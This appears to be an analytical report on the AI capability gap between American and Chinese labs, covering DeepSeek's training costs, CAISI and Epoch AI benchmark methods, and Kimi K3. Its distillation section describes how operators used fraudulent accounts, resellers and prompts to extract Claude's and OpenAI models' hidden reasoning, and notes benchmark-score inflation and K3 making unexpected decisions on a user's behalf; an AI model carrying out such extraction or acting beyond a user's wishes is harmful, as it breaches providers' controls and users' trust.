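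| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of chip-hours is believable. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.66 million chip-hours, each chip would have to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, which is roughly a sixth of the H800's maximum with 8-bit numbers and an ordinary rate for a large training run.

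But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, most of the work on R1, and the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. V3 was cheap to train, but developing it from scratch would have cost more than $5.6 million. The comparison with $100 million for GPT-4o is not worth much, since outsiders do not know what OpenAI's costs include.

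### The first official measurements

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the US government's first evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

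CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's V3.1 for a similar level of performance. This is consistent with the low cost of training V3, because the price of completing a task depends on how many tokens the model needs and what the provider charges for them.

In November CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The following scores, in percent, come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and the dates show when each model was released.

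| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting security flaws) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
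| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

The lag depended heavily on the kind of task. On this mathematics test, K2 Thinking had overtaken GPT-5 three months after GPT-5's release. At fixing software and exploiting security flaws, it still trailed Claude Opus 4, so the lag there was more than five months, the time since Opus 4's release. Chinese labs were close on questions with short answers and further behind on tasks that take many steps with software tools. They were also improving quickly. DeepSeek's score for fixing bugs more than doubled in the seven months between R1 and V3.1.

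CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the September release to declare that "American AI dominates". That overstates the results, several of which favour the Chinese model. Most of the benchmarks in the table are public, so other researchers can repeat those tests.

### How distillation works

Distillation also helped Chinese labs improve, though it is difficult to say by how much. To distil another company's model, a lab writes many prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.

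The stronger model can also create thousands of tasks for training the weaker model by reinforcement learning, or grade the weaker model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Distillation is good at transferring habits, such as how to lay out a proof, when to check a result, or which software tool to try next. For example, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the versions refined by the models' original developers. The method works best when the training text includes the reasoning as well as the answer, because the model being trained can then learn the steps.

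Distillation is worse at transferring broad knowledge. A model acquires most of this knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens, and a few million answers on programming contain little history or medicine. Long tasks are also difficult to learn by imitation. The student model is trained on how the stronger model handled the situations it got into, but it will make different mistakes and may have no example of how to recover from them. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. CAISI's tests found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse, but this doesn't show that distillation was the cause, since a lab can also neglect safety training.

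American labs have tried to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning, but distillers have found ways around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

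A single distillation request looks like an ordinary one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which thousands of paying customers might write. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Distillers make this pattern harder to see by going through companies that resell access. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese programmers who merely want to use it also have reason to go through resellers, which makes a false account alone weak evidence of distillation.

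### The accusations

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total. All three targeted the same skills, mainly programming, using software tools and reasoning over many steps.

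Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI also told a House committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

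The accusations grew in April, when a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude in about two months (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In July Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, to train Kimi K3.

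In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the startup StepFun. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. They also said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes, is different from government direction.

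The models' release dates weaken part of the advisory's case. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that distillation fed the training of V3 and R1, and that DeepSeek targeted models including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those four came out after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but of the models listed, only some variants of GPT-4 are old enough to have contributed to the original releases, which shook the stock market.

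The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. If they meant what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is small. Anthropic charged about $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-range models in 2025, so a billion tokens would have cost about $15,000. The complaint makes more sense if they meant what American labs had spent building the models that generated the data, although almost every AI company's accounts omit the cost of other people's work in the same way.

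### The replies

The companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and none of the six in the September advisory answered The Next Web. Alibaba did not reply even to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded that Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", Xian wrote, as quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The timing is a good argument against the idea that Fable 5 was the basis of K3, since pretraining alone takes weeks or months. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from Fable 5, because V3's refinement after pretraining took only 5,000 GPU-hours,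 and MiniMax had shown that a lab can begin collecting answers from a new model within a day. It also does not address the claim that Moonshot used older Claude models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied more formally. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In the same newspaper, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

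The charge of a double standard has some merit. American labs are defending lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers whose work they used for training without permission. Several AI experts cited by Shen also say, in effect, that "theft" is the wrong word, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the main complaint. Anthropic and the American agencies agree that distillation is a normal technique that labs routinely use on their own models, but they object to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breach of the terms of service. Neither the companies nor the ministry has specifically denied these.

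### Countermeasures

Anthropic has built software to recognise suspicious patterns across accounts, and it has tightened its checks on the education, research and startup accounts that distillers most often abused. It also shares technical clues with other labs and cloud companies. The effort has grown greatly. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in July 2026 that the company was closing accounts "on the order of millions" per week. So many accounts keep appearing that closing them does not seem to stop distillation, though it may make it slower and more expensive.

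The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Their most controversial proposal is that companies should secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for instance with less thorough reasoning. The change has to be secret because a distiller who noticed it would switch to another account. But an honest customer that tests software or analyses documents on a large scale can look much like a distiller, and if the detection software mistakes it for one, it will unknowingly pay for poor answers.

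Legal measures are less advanced. Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Anthropic also says chip controls would help, because a lab needs compute to train on the answers it has collected.

### Efficiency or copying

The importance of the two explanations varies by model, and efficiency explains more of DeepSeek's success in 2024 and early 2025. V3's design, which anyone can inspect, determines how much arithmetic each token takes, regardless of where the training text came from. R1-Zero improved by working on problems with checkable answers, not by imitating another model's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. Other models' answers could more easily have entered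 through the examples used to train the final R1. The pretraining text from the web also probably contained some writing by ChatGPT, as most web text now does, but neither source could account for the whole result.

DeepSeek built partly on earlier work. Google researchers had trained large mixture-of-experts models years before, and others had already worked on 8-bit training. DeepSeek's achievement was to improve these methods and make them work together on restricted chips. Burke thinks scarcity pushed Chinese labs to do this while American labs at first just added compute. That is plausible, but the advantage does not last once the methods are public, because American labs can use them too, on far more chips.

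Copying probably became more important in late 2025 and 2026. Anthropic says the three labs targeted programming and tool use, the skills in which CAISI had found Chinese models furthest behind. These skills are also expensive to teach from scratch, since a lab has to build thousands of realistic tasks and ways of checking them. The volumes copied are small compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3, but refinement needs far less text, so even a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a large difference.

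Chhabra has offered the only estimate of distillation's total effect. He put the American lead in July 2026 at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, which would mean that distillation had halved it. He gave no method for the estimate, and his company wants the government to act against its Chinese competitors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. A better test would be whether the lead grows after American labs block distillation, but nobody has managed to do so yet.

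A lab that relies on copying can still move quickly. It avoids many failed experiments because the leader has already shown what is possible, and it can start copying each new model as soon as the leader releases it. Once it has learned a skill by imitation, it can also use reinforcement learning to improve beyond the leader's level in fields where a computer can check the answers.

A lab that copies other labs' models cannot copy a model it can't access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The longer labs hold back their best models, the further behind a copier falls. A copier also still needs the compute to train a good base model and to serve its customers. If the American labs stopped advancing, a lab that could only copy would soon have nothing new to copy, but labs that can pretrain a model like V3 and improve it as DeepSeek improved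 R1-Zero could continue on their own, more slowly.

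## April and May 2026: two measurements that disagreed

In April 2026 Stanford HAI concluded in its yearly AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", putting the American lead at 2.7 percent. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Both conclusions come from sound data, although they seem incompatible. Stanford HAI counted votes on which of two answers people prefer and gave the result as a percentage, while CAISI used tasks that a model either solves or fails and gave the result in months.

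### From votes to a percentage

The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where people type in a prompt, see the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the probability that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison, and every 400 points of lead multiplies the higher-rated model's odds by ten. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. This 39-point difference means voters prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

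Stanford HAI apparently got 2.7 percent by dividing the 39-point lead by a rating of 1,464. This percentage means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about who wins, but the same lead would then be 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4 percent. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Stanford HAI gives the lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, probably because it divided the same 49 points by two different ratings.

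Some readers mistook the 2.7 percent figure, a ratio of Arena ratings, for a difference in percentage points. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023, and described the American lead as "less than three percentage points". The 2023 figures were differences in scores on major benchmarks, which are meaningful but cannot be compared with a ratio of Arena ratings.

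The ratings are more informative than the percentage. By this measure, the American lead grew from five points in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was nearly even with the best American model, to 39 points in March 2026. The top American score rose from 1,405 to 1,503 over the same period, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead amounts to roughly five months of progress.

Voting also tends to make models look alike. When two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose on style or almost at random, and each model's share of the vote drifts towards 50 percent. Few voters will check whether a long program works. Developers can also tune their models to the site. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and others which found that training on Arena-style conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect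 adaptation to the platform. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb such rankings, which Meta disputed. Arena is a good measure of which model people like to talk to, but a weak measure of which model can do difficult work without help.

### The model behind the eight months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved.

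| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
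| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 79 | 63 | not tested | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All domains | Estimated capability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

A simple average of the nine scores would be misleading, because an extra point on a hard test is worth more than one on an easy test, and because not every model has taken every test. CAISI therefore used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

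p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the successes and failures in the data. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high capability. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. To plot the two countries' progress over time, it fitted the statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

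CAISI then rated the models' capabilities on a scale like the one used for chess. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a difference of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week as V4, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the gap narrows to 9 percentage points.

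The 460 points are not directly comparable with Arena's 39, although 400 points represent a factor of ten in the odds on both scales. Arena's scale measures the odds of winning a vote against the other model, while CAISI's measures the odds of completing a task. A model can be far more likely to solve hard problems and still win only a few more votes if most voters ask easy questions.

The two comparisons also involved different models. Stanford HAI collected its data in March, before GPT-5.5 came out, and the top model in its comparison was Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, which means it would solve about 76 percent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. More than half of CAISI's 460-point gap therefore came from one model, GPT-5.5, which was released too late for the AI Index. CAISI did not report a score for ByteDance's model, the best Chinese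 model on Arena.

The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The two models performed about equally well. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's successive best models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### Three benchmarks decide the result

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 was close to GPT-5.5, with an average difference of four percentage points. On the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the average difference was 35 points. These three carry half the total weight of the nine benchmarks in the table, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one in their domain and PortBench shares its domain with just one other.

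This is the main technical objection of Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a review of new open-weight models. They point out that CAISI gave V4 only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond exercises and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the whole set. They also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. The first is a weakness because the estimated 32 percent is V4's only result in a domain that makes up a fifth of the total. The second matters less, since CAISI scored all the models the same way.

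It is reasonable for hard tests to decide the result, since every model in the table scored at least 90 percent in mathematics, and a test that every model passes cannot show which is ahead. But the method assumes that one number describes a model's capability in every field, and this fits V4 badly. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests but solved fewer than half as many of the hacking exercises. The 93 percent figure therefore averages quite different fields. It overstates GPT-5.5's advantage in competition mathematics and may understate that advantage in cybersecurity.

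CAISI gives both GPT-5.5 and V4 a margin of error of 28 points either way at 95 percent confidence, so chance alone could hardly produce a gap of 460. But that margin does not account for the choice of benchmarks, which could move the result by much more than 28 points. In its guidance on statistics, NIST makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark and its accuracy on all similar questions. Claims about which country leads are broader still, because they concern performance on all the kinds of work that people might want a model to do.

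Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's test setup. For programming tasks, each model worked in a simple loop, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next until it had used up a fixed allowance of text. Programmers normally use models inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and developers train their models for such software. Brand and Lambert mention that tests with simple setups can make it look impossible for AI to port an application to another programming language, although an AI had just helped to do this for Bun, a large programming tool.

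Better software would probably raise every model's scores, but it is hard to know whether V4 or GPT-5.5 would gain more. Small changes in presentation can also matter. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, leaving out the developer's short formatting instructions lowered the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, more than the difference between V4 and GPT-5.5 on those tests. Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap between open-weight and closed models, which Brand thinks is smaller than Lambert does.

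### Tests that DeepSeek chose and tests it had not seen

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they chose different benchmarks. CAISI says that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek claimed less in its text. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its statement that V4 was "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trailed the frontier by about three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the model as feeling further behind than that. Estimates of V4's lag therefore range from about two to eight months, depending on the tests used.

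There is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated the GPQA-Diamond test. But developers everywhere report somewhat flattering numbers. *Close, But How Close* (2026), a project of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 of developers' published scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The published scores were on average five percentage points higher. This gap differed between American and Chinese developers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.29, so a difference at least this large would appear 29 percent of the time if the two groups were equally biased). The paper also found that the American lead ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the method, which is another reason not to rely much on Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7.

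The lag tends to be longer on private, or held-out, benchmarks. Epoch AI says the evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on these tests, and considers it plausible that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the finding applies to them. This gap can arise without cheating, because public questions can slip into the training data unnoticed and a lab can build practice tasks that resemble a well-known test.

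Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds an economic explanation. American labs pay very large sums for new sets of training tasks, and followers, often Chinese labs, buy the same sets later at a steep discount. Followers can therefore catch up on skills that the industry has worked on for a year or two, such as programming, while remaining behind on newer ones in accounting, law or health care. Lambert assumes that Chinese labs concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. But he calls it naive to think that this explains their success, and he notes that an American model, Gemini 3, had excellent scores but was little used in agent software, although the scores were supposed to predict such use.

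The two software benchmarks don't settle whether V4 owes its public scores to preparation. V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. The wider gap on the private test would fit preparation, but OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, almost the same as V4's 74 and 44. Either OpenAI also prepared its small model for the public test, or PortBench is harder and so separates strong models from weaker ones more clearly. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that benchmark is based on exercises from a public website, which further complicates the preparation explanation.

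Private tests can also be biased. CAISI downloaded V4 and ran it on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions, but to test GPT-5.5 or a Claude model, CAISI had to send the questions to a cloud service. CAISI describes the ARC-AGI-2 set as "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen it. If American developers had learned anything from earlier rounds of testing, the American lead would look larger than it was, though nobody has shown that this happened.

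### Secrecy, cost and the government's interest

CAISI's result depends a good deal on PortBench, a private test that outsiders cannot repeat. Publishing the tasks would make them useless as a private test, but CAISI has promised a detailed description. Its later report on GLM-5.2 gave V4's PortBench score as 43.8 percent, with a margin of 5.4, and GPT-5.5's as 78.0 percent, with a margin of 2.6. The difference is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of programs. Readers still have to trust CAISI's judgement that rewriting small programs is a good test of software engineering.

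CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It wanted a model of similar ability, so it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, and it left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

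V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but it cost less for output and only about a fifth as much for input that it had recently processed. The last price matters for long tasks because the model processes the same text again at every step. CAISI's comparison helps a customer find the cheapest model of about V4's ability, but not decide whether GPT-5.5 is worth the extra money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a fellow there, described V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. His claim and CAISI's can both be true, because CAISI had excluded the expensive competitors from its comparison.

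CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, and a steady American lead makes those controls look successful. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that in international discussions it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". In response to the suspicion of bias, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and published findings that were awkward for American companies, including V4's lower cost.

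Choosing benchmarks in advance is a good but incomplete safeguard. CAISI already knew from its 2025 tests that Chinese models were weakest in software engineering and cybersecurity, so it could have guessed which kinds of benchmark would favour the United States. The set has also changed. The results CAISI published in July for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 had been 33 points behind. Dropping that test, if anything, helped the Chinese model, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make Chinese models look bad. It also means that CAISI's successive estimates are not strictly comparable.

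### Epoch AI's index and the counting of months

Epoch AI has no government role and uses a different set of benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index also combines many tests into one score, using a form of item response theory. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. On Arena, by contrast, American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025.

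To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It repeats this for every day and averages the results. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months, slightly above the average.

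Seven months became the standard figure in Washington. Two of the three fellows who assessed V4 for the Council on Foreign Relations said it was consistent with an American lead of about seven months. One of them, Chris McGuire, argued that the export controls had helped produce this lead and that stricter ones could stretch it to years. But seven months is an average over three years, so it does not describe the lead in April 2026. The agreement with V4 is also looser than it sounds, because almost any lag between four and 14 months would have been consistent with Epoch AI's range.

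Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026, half the lag CAISI had found for V4. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided when an open-weight model had caught up. It recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those samples, a test that favors the open-weight model. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

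The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released a few days before V4, scored 151.6 on the index, just above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro (about 153.5). OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Counting from the release of the model that K2.6 matched gives a lag of more than eight months, while counting from when the frontier passed K2.6's level gives five. The answers differ because the frontier advances in jumps, and neither is wrong. CAISI's comparison of V4 with GPT-5 takes the first approach, and Epoch AI's method takes the second.

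A third way to estimate the lag is to convert the gap in points into months. Over those five months, the best closed model was on average eight points ahead of the best open-weight one. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open-weight lab improving as fast as OpenAI did would therefore need more than eight months to match the level the closed models had already reached, though Epoch AI's headline figure for the same data is four months.

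Together, these results put the leading Chinese models between four and eight months behind in spring 2026. The gap was probably closer to eight months on long, unfamiliar tasks and closer to four on familiar kinds of questions. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may have been larger, because the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

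## July to December 2026: Kimi K3 and the position at the end of the year

The spring estimates of four to eight months were soon out of date. On 16 June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines benchmark results into an Intelligence Index, gave the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 points each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2, which scored 51, and on 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored 57. Within a month, the gap between Fable 5 and the best Chinese open-weight model had fallen from 16 points to three.

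### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Both models are mixtures of experts, but K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, while V3 uses eight of 256. Moonshot also changed how information moves between layers. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. K3's layers can instead select the results of particular earlier layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, credits these changes and better training data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which means it should need roughly 40 percent of the compute to reach the same level.

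Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A selection shows how uneven the results were.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
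| FrontierSWE (difficult programming tasks) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| PostTrain Bench (refining other AI models) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Moonshot ran K3's tests itself, but a private test gave a similar result. Artificial Analysis does not show developers the tasks in AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long office projects. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that K3 came second on it with 1,547 points, behind Fable 5 (1,583) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,495). Practice on public questions therefore cannot explain all of K3's success.

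Axios's *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that K3 had also passed both American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see), and concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. But Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience", and warned that it sometimes made unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) likewise called K3 only "close to" the leading closed models.

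The chip and AI analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 could outscore Fable 5 on benchmarks they had selected. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI, as a competitor of Moonshot, has little reason to praise its model.

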